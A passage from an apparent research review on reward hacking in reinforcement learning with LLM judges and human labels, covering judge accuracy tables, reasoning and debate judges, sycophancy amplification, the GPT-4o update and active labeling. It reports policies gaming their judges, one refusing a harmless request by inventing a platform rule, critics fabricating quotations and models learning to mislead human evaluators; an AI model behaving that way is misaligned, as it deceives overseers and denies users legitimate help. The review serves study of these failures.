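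| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 45 | 2,900 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 17 | 1,100 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 23 | 1,500 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 17 | 1,100 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 22 | 1,400 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 19 | 1,200 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 13 | 800 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 900 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 18 | 1,200 | 0.98 |
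| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 34 | 2,200 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 17 | 1,100 | 0.97 |

Exploitation therefore began after about 800 to 3,200 scored answers, which is very few for reinforcement learning. The policies were already writing fluent wrong solutions, some of which the judges accepted, so exposure was high from the first step and the policies didn't have to discover a strange string first. In one solution that Qwen2.5-7B accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

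The judges accepted more and more answers, but the policies got no better at mathematics. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's held-out answers rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Average accuracy never rose more than 4 points above its starting value in any of the 12 pairings, and it fell to 2% with OLMo-2-1B as the judge.

Flat accuracy could also mean that the training recipe was too weak to teach anything. Wang therefore repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' scores were the reason its accuracy had stayed flat. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could easily be chance, so the judges may not be why it failed to improve. However, training on the answer key didn't cause the steep declines that came with the weakest judges.

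### What the pairings can and can't separate

Policies tended to fool more accurate judges less deeply. The rank correlation between depth and the judge's AUC was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, policies also fooled the larger judge less deeply. Size predicted depth poorly across families, where the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

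Two comparisons that Wang chose in advance count against the gap account. Wang measured the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. The gap was 2.40 between Qwen2.5-3B and the smaller policy, and 1.49 between Qwen2.5-7B and the larger one. Under the gap account, the first judge should have resisted exploitation at least as long as the second, because it was further ahead of its policy. Instead, exploitation of the first judge began 2.6 times sooner and went twice as deep. The other comparison came out the same way.

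Twelve pairings still can't separate the two accounts statistically. With only two policies, the gap is the judge's AUC, rescaled, minus one of two constants. Depth correlated at −0.30 with the gap and −0.69 with AUC, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.95 to 0.00. Onset correlated at 0.15 with the gap and 0.51 with AUC, and both intervals include zero.

The experiment also barely tests judges weaker than the policy, which is the case the gap account is mainly about. Only Qwen3-0.6B was smaller than the policy it judged, and it solved the problems almost as well (58.5% against 61%). The policy began to exploit it at about the same step as it did Qwen2.5-1.5B.

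Other studies have varied the policy while keeping the judge fixed, with mixed results. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical run, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Exploitation started at about the same level and grew about as much as it had with the 7-billion-parameter policy, which fits the view that exploitation depends on the judge.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, 2026) found a pattern closer to the gap account, but only with one kind of judge. They trained policies to write stories, using a 4-billion-parameter judge to choose between pairs of stories and a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. When the smaller judge reasoned before choosing, the two smallest policies were still near their best after about 460 steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and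 the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. With a judge of the same size that answered directly, the 8-billion-parameter policy didn't peak until step 450. The size gap between judge and policy was the same in both cases, so that gap alone can't explain when the decline began.

The judge account has more support when the judge is at least as capable as the policy. No one has yet distinguished between the two accounts when the judge is weaker.

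### Accuracy on which answers?

A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers can still be easier to exploit, because accuracy on those answers can miss the errors that policies exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a verifier with the original model that its developers had fine-tuned to make it. The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate on the policy's own answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and the original model in only one. The fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%. Among the study's four main judges, exploited patterns tended to occur with the more accurate ones.

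This doesn't contradict Wang's result, because the exploits were of different kinds. In Wang's runs they were ordinary-looking wrong solutions, and AUC measures how well a judge tells those from right ones. In Lyu and colleagues' runs they were strings that an ordinary test set doesn't contain, so AUC on such a set doesn't measure how well a judge rejects them.

How a judge reaches its verdict can also matter more than its size. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own verdicts about its answers to GSM8K problems. Zhou told the model to answer without showing its reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed the same. A 14-billion-parameter judge still accepted 77% of the resulting wrong answers.

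Zhou then changed the instructions given to the small judge. When told to recompute the answer and reject if unsure, it accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted 1.2%. The judge could solve 93% of these problems, but seeing a plausible wrong answer usually led it to accept that answer.

Zhou explains the improvement with a simple bound. If a judge arrives at its own answer independently and accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. On problems that the policy got wrong,

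false-positive rate ≤ 1 − share of those problems that the judge solves

The bound helps only if the judge can do the task. On programming problems, a judge with 8 billion parameters was harder to fool when it wrote a solution first, but one with 1.7 billion was slightly easier to fool. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, so it doesn't yet work for essays.

### Judges that reason before scoring

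For open-ended tasks, a developer can instead let the judge reason at length before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on general instructions in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge to score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly, while others were trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then to score through reinforcement learning. They then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps.

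Every policy that trained on a direct judge eventually hacked it. Larger direct judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed this and let the gold score peak higher, but the score still fell badly by the end. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The sudden improvement came from an exploit that also worked on the gold judge. In one example, the instruction asked for at least 350 words on habits a person should change to become successful. The trained model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, refused and cited a platform policy. It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, praised the refusal, and invented a rule that banned this exact request. The gold judge accepted this as a correct refusal. The model used the same strategy consistently in the roughly 100 answers the experimenters inspected,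 and several rewrites of the gold judge's prompt failed to stop it.

The exploit also worked on judges that were not used in training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Experimenters who looked only at scores would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

The reasoning judges probably learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without access to the gold judge's reasoning. One of these, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with the gold judge as well as the successful 4-billion-parameter judge did (86.0 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement). Policies still hacked it in the usual way, and their gold scores stayed low. The successful judge differed in that it had been trained to imitate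 the gold judge's reasoning.

Raychev and colleagues found the opposite. Their reasoning judges were more accurate than their direct judges on a fixed test set at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings the gold judge gave higher ratings to the policies trained on direct judges. Those policies also fell less from their peak rating by the end of training, losing 60 points on average, compared with 130 for policies trained on reasoning judges. Even among reasoning judges, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

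The two studies used different tasks and training methods, but in both, the judges that did best matched the gold judge in whether they reasoned before answering. Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasons, while Raychev and colleagues' answers directly. Raychev and colleagues say their direct judges may share preferences with the gold judge that have little to do with quality. When they asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from the direct judges' policies in 42, which is no clear preference. With a 4-billion-parameter judge and policy, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best policy began with the same line.

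So neither experiment shows which kind of judge leads to answers that people would prefer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, add some evidence from rubrics for medical and scientific questions. They had judges explain each verdict before giving it, after giving it, or not at all. Explaining afterward produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, and explaining first did so in 3. They suggest that when a weak judge writes its critique first, a faulty critique can lead it to a wrong verdict. The gold standard was again a language model, and the differences were mostly small.

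### Adding a critic

In *debate training*, the judge stays the same but gets more help. Kenton and colleagues trained one policy to play two roles. As the generator, it solved a hard mathematics problem, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker judge then voted eight times on whether the generator's final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favor, r, and the critic's reward was 1 − r.

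The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 67% of the problems by itself. The policy began slightly below that level and soon passed it. Without a critic, the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined as it learned to hack the judge, often by adding commentary that impersonated the judge. This occurred in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. With an answer key as the reward, it peaked at 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered

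(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the performance gap between the judge alone and the answer key.

The percentage makes a gain of two points sound large, and it depends on a single run with the answer key. The lasting accuracy is the more useful result, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks and need a method that still works if they train too long.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The policy hacked this judge sooner. When the weakened judge had a critic and a rebuttal from the generator, accuracy came close to what the normal judge achieved with a critic alone. The earlier hacking fits both accounts, because weakening the judge made it less accurate and widened the policy's lead over it.

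The critic is also a policy, and it can hack the judge. When critiques had no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think this will happen by default unless developers restrict the players. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped the critic from winning by writing more, but they also keep it from explaining a subtle error properly. With the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution even under a length limit.

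In a separate experiment, an honest critic, rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict, improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when it graded them directly. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions didn't help either, and the policy hacked that setup faster than the ordinary one.

### What a careful verdict costs

A judge can delay exploitation without making it shallower, and vice versa. In Wang's runs with the larger policy, exploitation of Llama-3.2-3B began later than exploitation of Qwen2.5-3B (step 34 against step 22) but ended up deeper (0.80 against 0.65). The larger direct judges in Liu and colleagues' study only delayed exploitation. A delay helps only if the developer stops training before the damage is done, whereas shallower exploitation limits the damage even if nobody notices it.

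Wang's figures allow a rough comparison of a larger judge's benefits with the extra compute it needs. If compute per verdict is proportional to the judge's size, replacing Qwen2.5-1.5B with Qwen2.5-7B increases it nearly fivefold. For the smaller policy, the larger judge delays the onset of exploitation by a factor of only 3.5, but it also reduces the depth from 0.98 to 0.37. After 150 steps, that policy still solved 33% of held-out problems with the larger judge, compared with 9% with the smaller one.

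For the same money, the developer could have bought nearly five times as many verdicts from the smaller judge. The policy began to exploit that judge after about 900 verdicts, so most of the extra ones would have rewarded more exploitation. On these figures, the stronger judge is the better purchase, although its verdicts only preserved the policy's accuracy.

The best judges cost much more than weaker ones. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-use agents, reports that judging its full test set once costs about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5. On the hardest cases, these judges were 69.7% and 67.3% accurate, while the best judge under $3 was 57.0% accurate. The gap was smaller on the full set, where a judge 42 times cheaper was only about 3 points less accurate. The hard cases are probably the better guide for training, because a policy moves toward the answers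 that its judge gets wrong.

Reasoning also increases the compute a judge needs. The most thorough judge in Liu and colleagues' study wrote 982 tokens per verdict on average, 23 times as many as the one that reasoned least, and the reasoning judges used as many processors as policy training did. Having the judge compare answers in pairs made training about six times slower. Debate needs a critique for every solution. It also needs more training steps, partly because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

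A larger model isn't always a better judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests on medical rubrics, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel of frontier models on 90.4% of criteria and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is larger than GPT-OSS-20B, agreed on only 61.9%. In five of eight comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter judge that gave its verdict before explaining it trained a better policy than a 20-billion-parameter judge that explained first.

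Developers can also save money by checking fewer answers. *JURY-RL* (2026) has the policy answer each mathematics question several times and sends only the most common answer to a formal proof checker. This adds about 200 seconds to a training step with 128 questions.

Another option is to keep the weaker judge and change the training algorithm. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalizes large gradients, which appeared in its experiments when hacking began. On GSM8K, a weaker judge with this penalty gave the same result as a stronger judge without it.

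## Whether human labels are harder to exploit

The fourth premise is that scarce human labels are harder for a policy to exploit than an LLM judge. This combines three claims: people make fewer systematic errors, they give too few labels for a policy to find those errors, and they notice a new trick and stop rewarding it. The last two apply mainly when people score the policy's own answers, which is rare. Usually a reward model trained on earlier labels scores every answer. It can reproduce the labelers' biases, and the way it scores doesn't change unless somebody retrains it.

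### Whether people make fewer systematic errors

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that people often describe human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias", and it describes AI feedback as the opposite, low-noise and high-bias. If so, errors in human labels should mostly slow training, while the more consistent errors in AI labels should give the policy something to exploit.

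There is some evidence that human labels are harder to exploit. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how people, reward models and LLM judges chose between ordinary answers and versions altered to be, for example, longer, vaguer or more full of jargon. Both kinds of model tended to favor the altered versions more than people did. Reward models' measured disagreement with people was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, and about 15% for a structured layout. LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness.

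Weaker biases can still be systematic. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that some users may not read both answers or may judge them by length, tone or formatting. It attributes many such biases to human judgment, so they are hard to remove while collecting votes. *Users as Annotators* (2025) adds that companies can monitor the annotators they hire more closely than their users. It proposes estimating how attentive each user is by having two different models write the answers. Filtering votes by this estimate should remove careless ones, but an attentive user can still prefer flattery.

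### How training amplifies a slight bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when labelers slightly prefer answers that agree with the user. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief.) With a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a number proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Let p be the share of answers that agreed with the false belief before training. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over those answers, and m₀ the average over the answers that corrected the user. Then

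change in the share that agree = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Agreement becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. If the policy already corrects the user almost every time, p(1 − p) is close to zero and the rate of agreement changes little.

For example, suppose labelers pick the agreeing answer over the correcting one 52.5% of the time, and all answers of the same kind are equally good. The fitted reward model then scores agreement 0.1 points higher. With β = 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A policy that agreed 30% of the time would end up agreeing 76% of the time. If labelers had preferred the correction by the same margin, the share would have fallen to about 5%. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but a bias too small to see easily in a sample of labels can still dominate the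 trained policy's behavior.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The result can't be attributed entirely to human labels, because public reward models may also be trained on labels from language models.

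### Wrong answers that convince people

In an early test with human evaluators, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. One answered questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs.

For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model for programs, so they imitated human checking. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the policy earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as two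 people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

The researchers then hired people to check answers from before and after training, without telling them which was which. They were paid more for correct verdicts. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For programs, 10 students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. The table shows the change in the share of all answers that people approved, and the share of wrong answers they accepted on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

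| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. With the first reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers, worse than guessing. They put in as much effort as they had before the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

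The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained coding model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the tests that evaluators thought of. In one case, its program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

These evaluators supplied no rewards. The policies learned to satisfy a proxy, and what they learned also led people to accept wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues trained on the gold reward instead, accuracy improved and the acceptance of wrong answers rose much less, which suggests that the proxy was the cause.

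### What a partial replication found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading task was almost impossible. The training program cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, so in about 86–88% of cases the policy couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models weren't given the passage at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

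They repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer policy that could read it, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the proxy reward rose. They then shortened the passage again and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the run no longer showed reward hacking, which they defined as accuracy falling while the proxy reward rises.

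Chandna and colleagues attribute the original hacking entirely to the missing text. This second result complicates that explanation, because the hacking also disappeared when the text was still missing and only the model and prompt had changed. They also didn't repeat the human study, and a policy could become more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat, as Wen and colleagues had reported.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that cutting long inputs is common, and that they withheld the passage from one of the reward models on purpose because people with limited time can't check a long article either. That is a reasonable way to model weak supervision, but their paper presented the setup as ordinary practice. The reading results are better evidence about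 supervisors who can't check the facts than about human labels in general.

The programming result is less affected. The training program cut about a third of the problem descriptions, and a length limit may have encouraged dense code, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the programming reward came from two simple tests meant to imitate people, so no part of the study trained a policy directly on human judgments.

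### Comparing AI labels with human labels

The best-known comparison is *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by Lee and colleagues at Google. They trained one reward model on human labels and another on a large language model's labels for the same pairs of answers, then used each reward model to train a policy. Human evaluators compared the policies with each other and with the model before reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of comparisons won and an estimate of that share for answers of equal length.

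| Comparison | Summaries | Equal length | Helpful dialogue | Equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against no reinforcement learning | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against no reinforcement learning | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

In a third task, evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless from the policy trained with AI labels, 76% from the one trained with human labels and 64% from the one trained without reinforcement learning. The AI labels cost an estimated $0.06 each and the human labels $0.67. These estimates use 2023 list prices and exclude the cost of training annotators.

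The reward models fitted to human labels predicted human preferences better, by 5.1 points for summaries and 8.2 for helpful dialogue, but this didn't produce better policies. Adding AI labels to the human ones didn't help either.

The study didn't measure exploitation, and its design would have hidden much of it. For each policy, Lee and colleagues took four high-reward versions from different points in training, then chose one based on an LLM judge's ratings and their own reading of a dozen examples. A policy that began exploiting its reward model late in training could therefore have looked as good as one that never did. Both kinds of policy added pointless periods and spaces to the ends of summaries, "possibly due to 'reward hacking'", and the researchers removed these before people saw the summaries. Because the evaluators were also human, they would probably have rewarded a policy trained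 on human labels for exploiting a common human bias.

More recent comparisons look at the quality of labels or verdicts, not at how soon a policy exploits them:

- *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports two sets of figures for the quality of preference labels. People working without language models scored 81% and 76%, and a language model alone scored 75% and 63%. People and a language model working together, with the help of a retrieval system, scored 93% and 84%.
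- In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four LLM judges preferred a trained policy to its untrained version in 56.7% to 62.0% of comparisons, while the majority of human annotators did so in 50.7%. It might seem that the policy had learned to please the LLM judges, but people also called far more ties. Without the ties, the policy won about 85% of the human verdicts and 83% of the majority verdicts of the LLM judges. The annotators were not experts, and the sample was small.

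The evidence that human labels have fewer systematic errors is mixed. People seem less drawn to some surface features than language models are, and their labels may be somewhat better, but policies trained on those labels didn't do better in the one direct comparison.

### Whether scarce labels hide people's errors

The best argument for using few human labels is that a rare exploit may never earn the policy any reward if people score only a few thousand of its answers. But the policy also learns little about the task from so few scores.

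The scarcity of human labels gives much less protection against common errors. Before any reinforcement learning, the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study already accepted 30% to 47% of wrong answers, so the policy could benefit without discovering anything unusual. Wang's policies began to exploit common errors in LLM judges within a few thousand scored answers. If people make such errors as consistently as those judges did, a similar number of human verdicts might be enough for a policy to learn to exploit them.

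Human feedback also isn't always scarce. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart reactions that users of Meta's AI assistant give to about one message in a thousand. The researchers fitted a reward model to a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, and used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter model. Training took about 10,000 steps with a batch size of 128, so the reward models scored at least a million answers.

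They compared three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, then tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The model learned to say goodbye, and the version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes did so at every turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This resembles the causal form of Goodhart's law, since farewells tend to accompany satisfying conversations but don't make them satisfying.

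Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The policy gained reward mainly by earning more real hearts, but hearts measure something different from helpfulness, so a more accurate reward model would not have solved the problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a larger case, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company adds that user feedback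 can favor agreeable answers.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are cheap, plentiful human labels. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update, says that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and that the update relied too heavily on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up also comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that this produces more sycophancy than independent labeling, because people who hold a false belief are grading answers that agree with it.

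Both cases help separate the effect of the volume of feedback from the effect of its source. Han and colleagues' three versions had the same labels and the same amount of training, so the extra goodbyes came from the weight on hearts. The baseline trained for just as long on reward models for helpfulness and safety, and showed no visible reward hacking. OpenAI likewise blames what the new signal rewarded and how heavily it was weighted, not the number of answers it scored. This suggests that the source did more harm than the volume, but it doesn't show that volume was harmless, because neither company reports a run with the same signal on fewer answers. The GPT-4o update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thinks several changes may have contributed.

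### Whether people notice a new trick

A person who reads "Thought process:" in place of a solution might accept it once by accident but would soon learn to reject it, whereas a fixed automated judge will keep accepting it. This is the strongest argument for human scoring, at least when the exploit is obvious.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the release of a new version of GPT-4o that the model felt slightly off. The company released it because its automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. Two days after finishing the release, OpenAI concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day. People caught the problem quickly, but only after users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped train the model and the trial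 had favored it.

Meta's case was similar. Users gave more hearts to the version that said goodbye too often, and researchers recognized the trick by reading its conversations. People who give feedback usually see one answer at a time, but a pattern such as constant flattery shows up only across many conversations. Developers can look for such patterns, but Wen and colleagues point out that subtle errors can mislead developers too. Their study can't show whether evaluators would have learned to spot the errors with practice, because each judged a question only once and didn't know which model had answered it.

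### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare direct human scores with an LLM judge's scores on equal terms and measure when exploitation begins. The closest is again the study by Lee and colleagues, which trained one summarization policy on an LLM judge's direct scores and another on scores from a reward model trained on human labels, rather than direct human scores. The first policy beat the untrained model in 74% of comparisons, and the second in 73%. The study didn't compare the two policies with each other or track exploitation.

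A proper test would train the same policy three times on problems with an answer key hidden from the policy. People would score every answer in the first run, an LLM judge would score them in the second, and a reward model fitted to a limited number of human labels would score them in the third. Comparing the first two runs would show whether people are harder to exploit than an LLM judge when both score the same number of answers. The third run would show how much of any advantage remains when a reward model replaces the people.

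Human scoring for a run like Wang's would be expensive but not prohibitive. Each of Wang's runs used 9,600 verdicts, which would cost about $6,400 at $0.67 per verdict. Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 to $3 for a three-minute verdict. At that rate, a run would cost between $14,000 and $29,000 and take 480 hours of work. Their own study took 150 hours, nearly enough time for 3,200 verdicts. By that point in Wang's runs, the policies had begun to exploit even the most resistant judge.

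## Choosing what to label and updating the judge during training

A developer who can collect only a few thousand trusted labels has to decide when to collect them and which answers to label. The simplest plan is to collect them all before training and keep the reward model fixed while the policy changes. In experiments, collecting some of the labels during training, on the policy's current answers, reduces overoptimization. Choosing carefully which answers to label can also cut the number of labels needed, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, but few studies have checked whether it reduces exploitation.

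### Why a fixed reward model goes out of date

The more a policy's answers differ from the ones labeled to train its reward model, the less reliable the reward model's scores become. New labels help because they cover the answers the policy writes now.

In the earlier best-of-n example, the starting policy wrote the overrated answer once in a thousand tries, so the answer would appear only about once in 500 comparisons. Once training has raised its frequency to 30%, about 210 of 500 comparisons would pair it with an ordinary answer. The same number of labels would then provide plenty of evidence against the exploit, as long as the labelers can tell that the answer is bad.

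To test what happens without such labels, Christiano and colleagues ran a version of their experiments in which they collected every comparison at the start of training. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. The comparisons came from the game's true score, so mistaken labels weren't the cause. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximized that part.

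In their standard method, labels arrive throughout training at a rate inversely proportional to the time elapsed, so each doubling of training time adds about the same number of labels. The early labels give the agent a usable reward model, and later ones correct that model as the agent reaches new situations.

### Repeating the process in rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how much repeated labeling helps. In each of four rounds, the current 410-million-parameter policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new proxy with 70 or 160 million parameters and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it.

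In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances, as long as each round's training restarted from the original policy. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

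Training the proxy on the labels from all rounds worked best, partly because it had up to four times as many labels. But a proxy trained on only the latest 1,000 labels also did much better in the fourth round than the first proxy had with the same number. So it matters which answers are labeled, as well as how many.

The choice of starting policy mattered too. The most reliable option was to restart from the original policy in every round and train it against the new proxy. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. A better proxy can't reward good answers that the policy no longer writes. Starting from a blend of old and new policies led to steady improvement on average, but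 the runs that had overoptimized badly didn't recover.

Restarting discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds and limits how far it can improve. The models were also very small, and the gold model labeled every pair by the same standard. Human labelers may be less consistent, and a new label helps only if the labeler isn't fooled. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the model after its training than before, so new labels from them might have reinforced the exploit.

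The reward model can also change continuously. *Cooper* (2025) trains the policy and the reward model together, and reports that this counters reward hacking and outperforms both a rule-based reward and a fixed reward model. The updates still depend on other language models, whose errors could pass into the reward model.

### Choosing pairs by disagreement

Labeling a random sample of current answers wastes effort on comparisons that the reward model already gets right. *Active learning* tries to spend labels where they will teach it most. A typical procedure has five steps:

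1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. Several reward models, together called an *ensemble*, predict which answer in each pair a labeler would prefer.
3. The developer selects the pairs on which their predictions vary most.
4. A person or a trusted judge labels those pairs.
5. The developer retrains the reward models, updates the policy and starts again.

The next table shows an example of one selection with three reward models. Each number is a model's estimate of the probability that a labeler would prefer the first answer.

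| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good summaries | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.0017 |
| A short answer and a detailed one | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.082 |
| A right answer and a wrong one with a favored phrase | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

The developer would send the second pair to a labeler. All three models rate the first pair as close to a toss-up, and another label would probably confirm that. At least one model must be badly wrong about the second pair. If the labeler prefers the short answer, training changes each model's score difference in proportion to 1 minus its prediction, which is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 for the three models. The third model therefore changes most, and the three models' predictions for similar pairs will probably differ less.

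Christiano and colleagues used this method with three reward models and ten times as many candidate pairs as they showed to people. They call it a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

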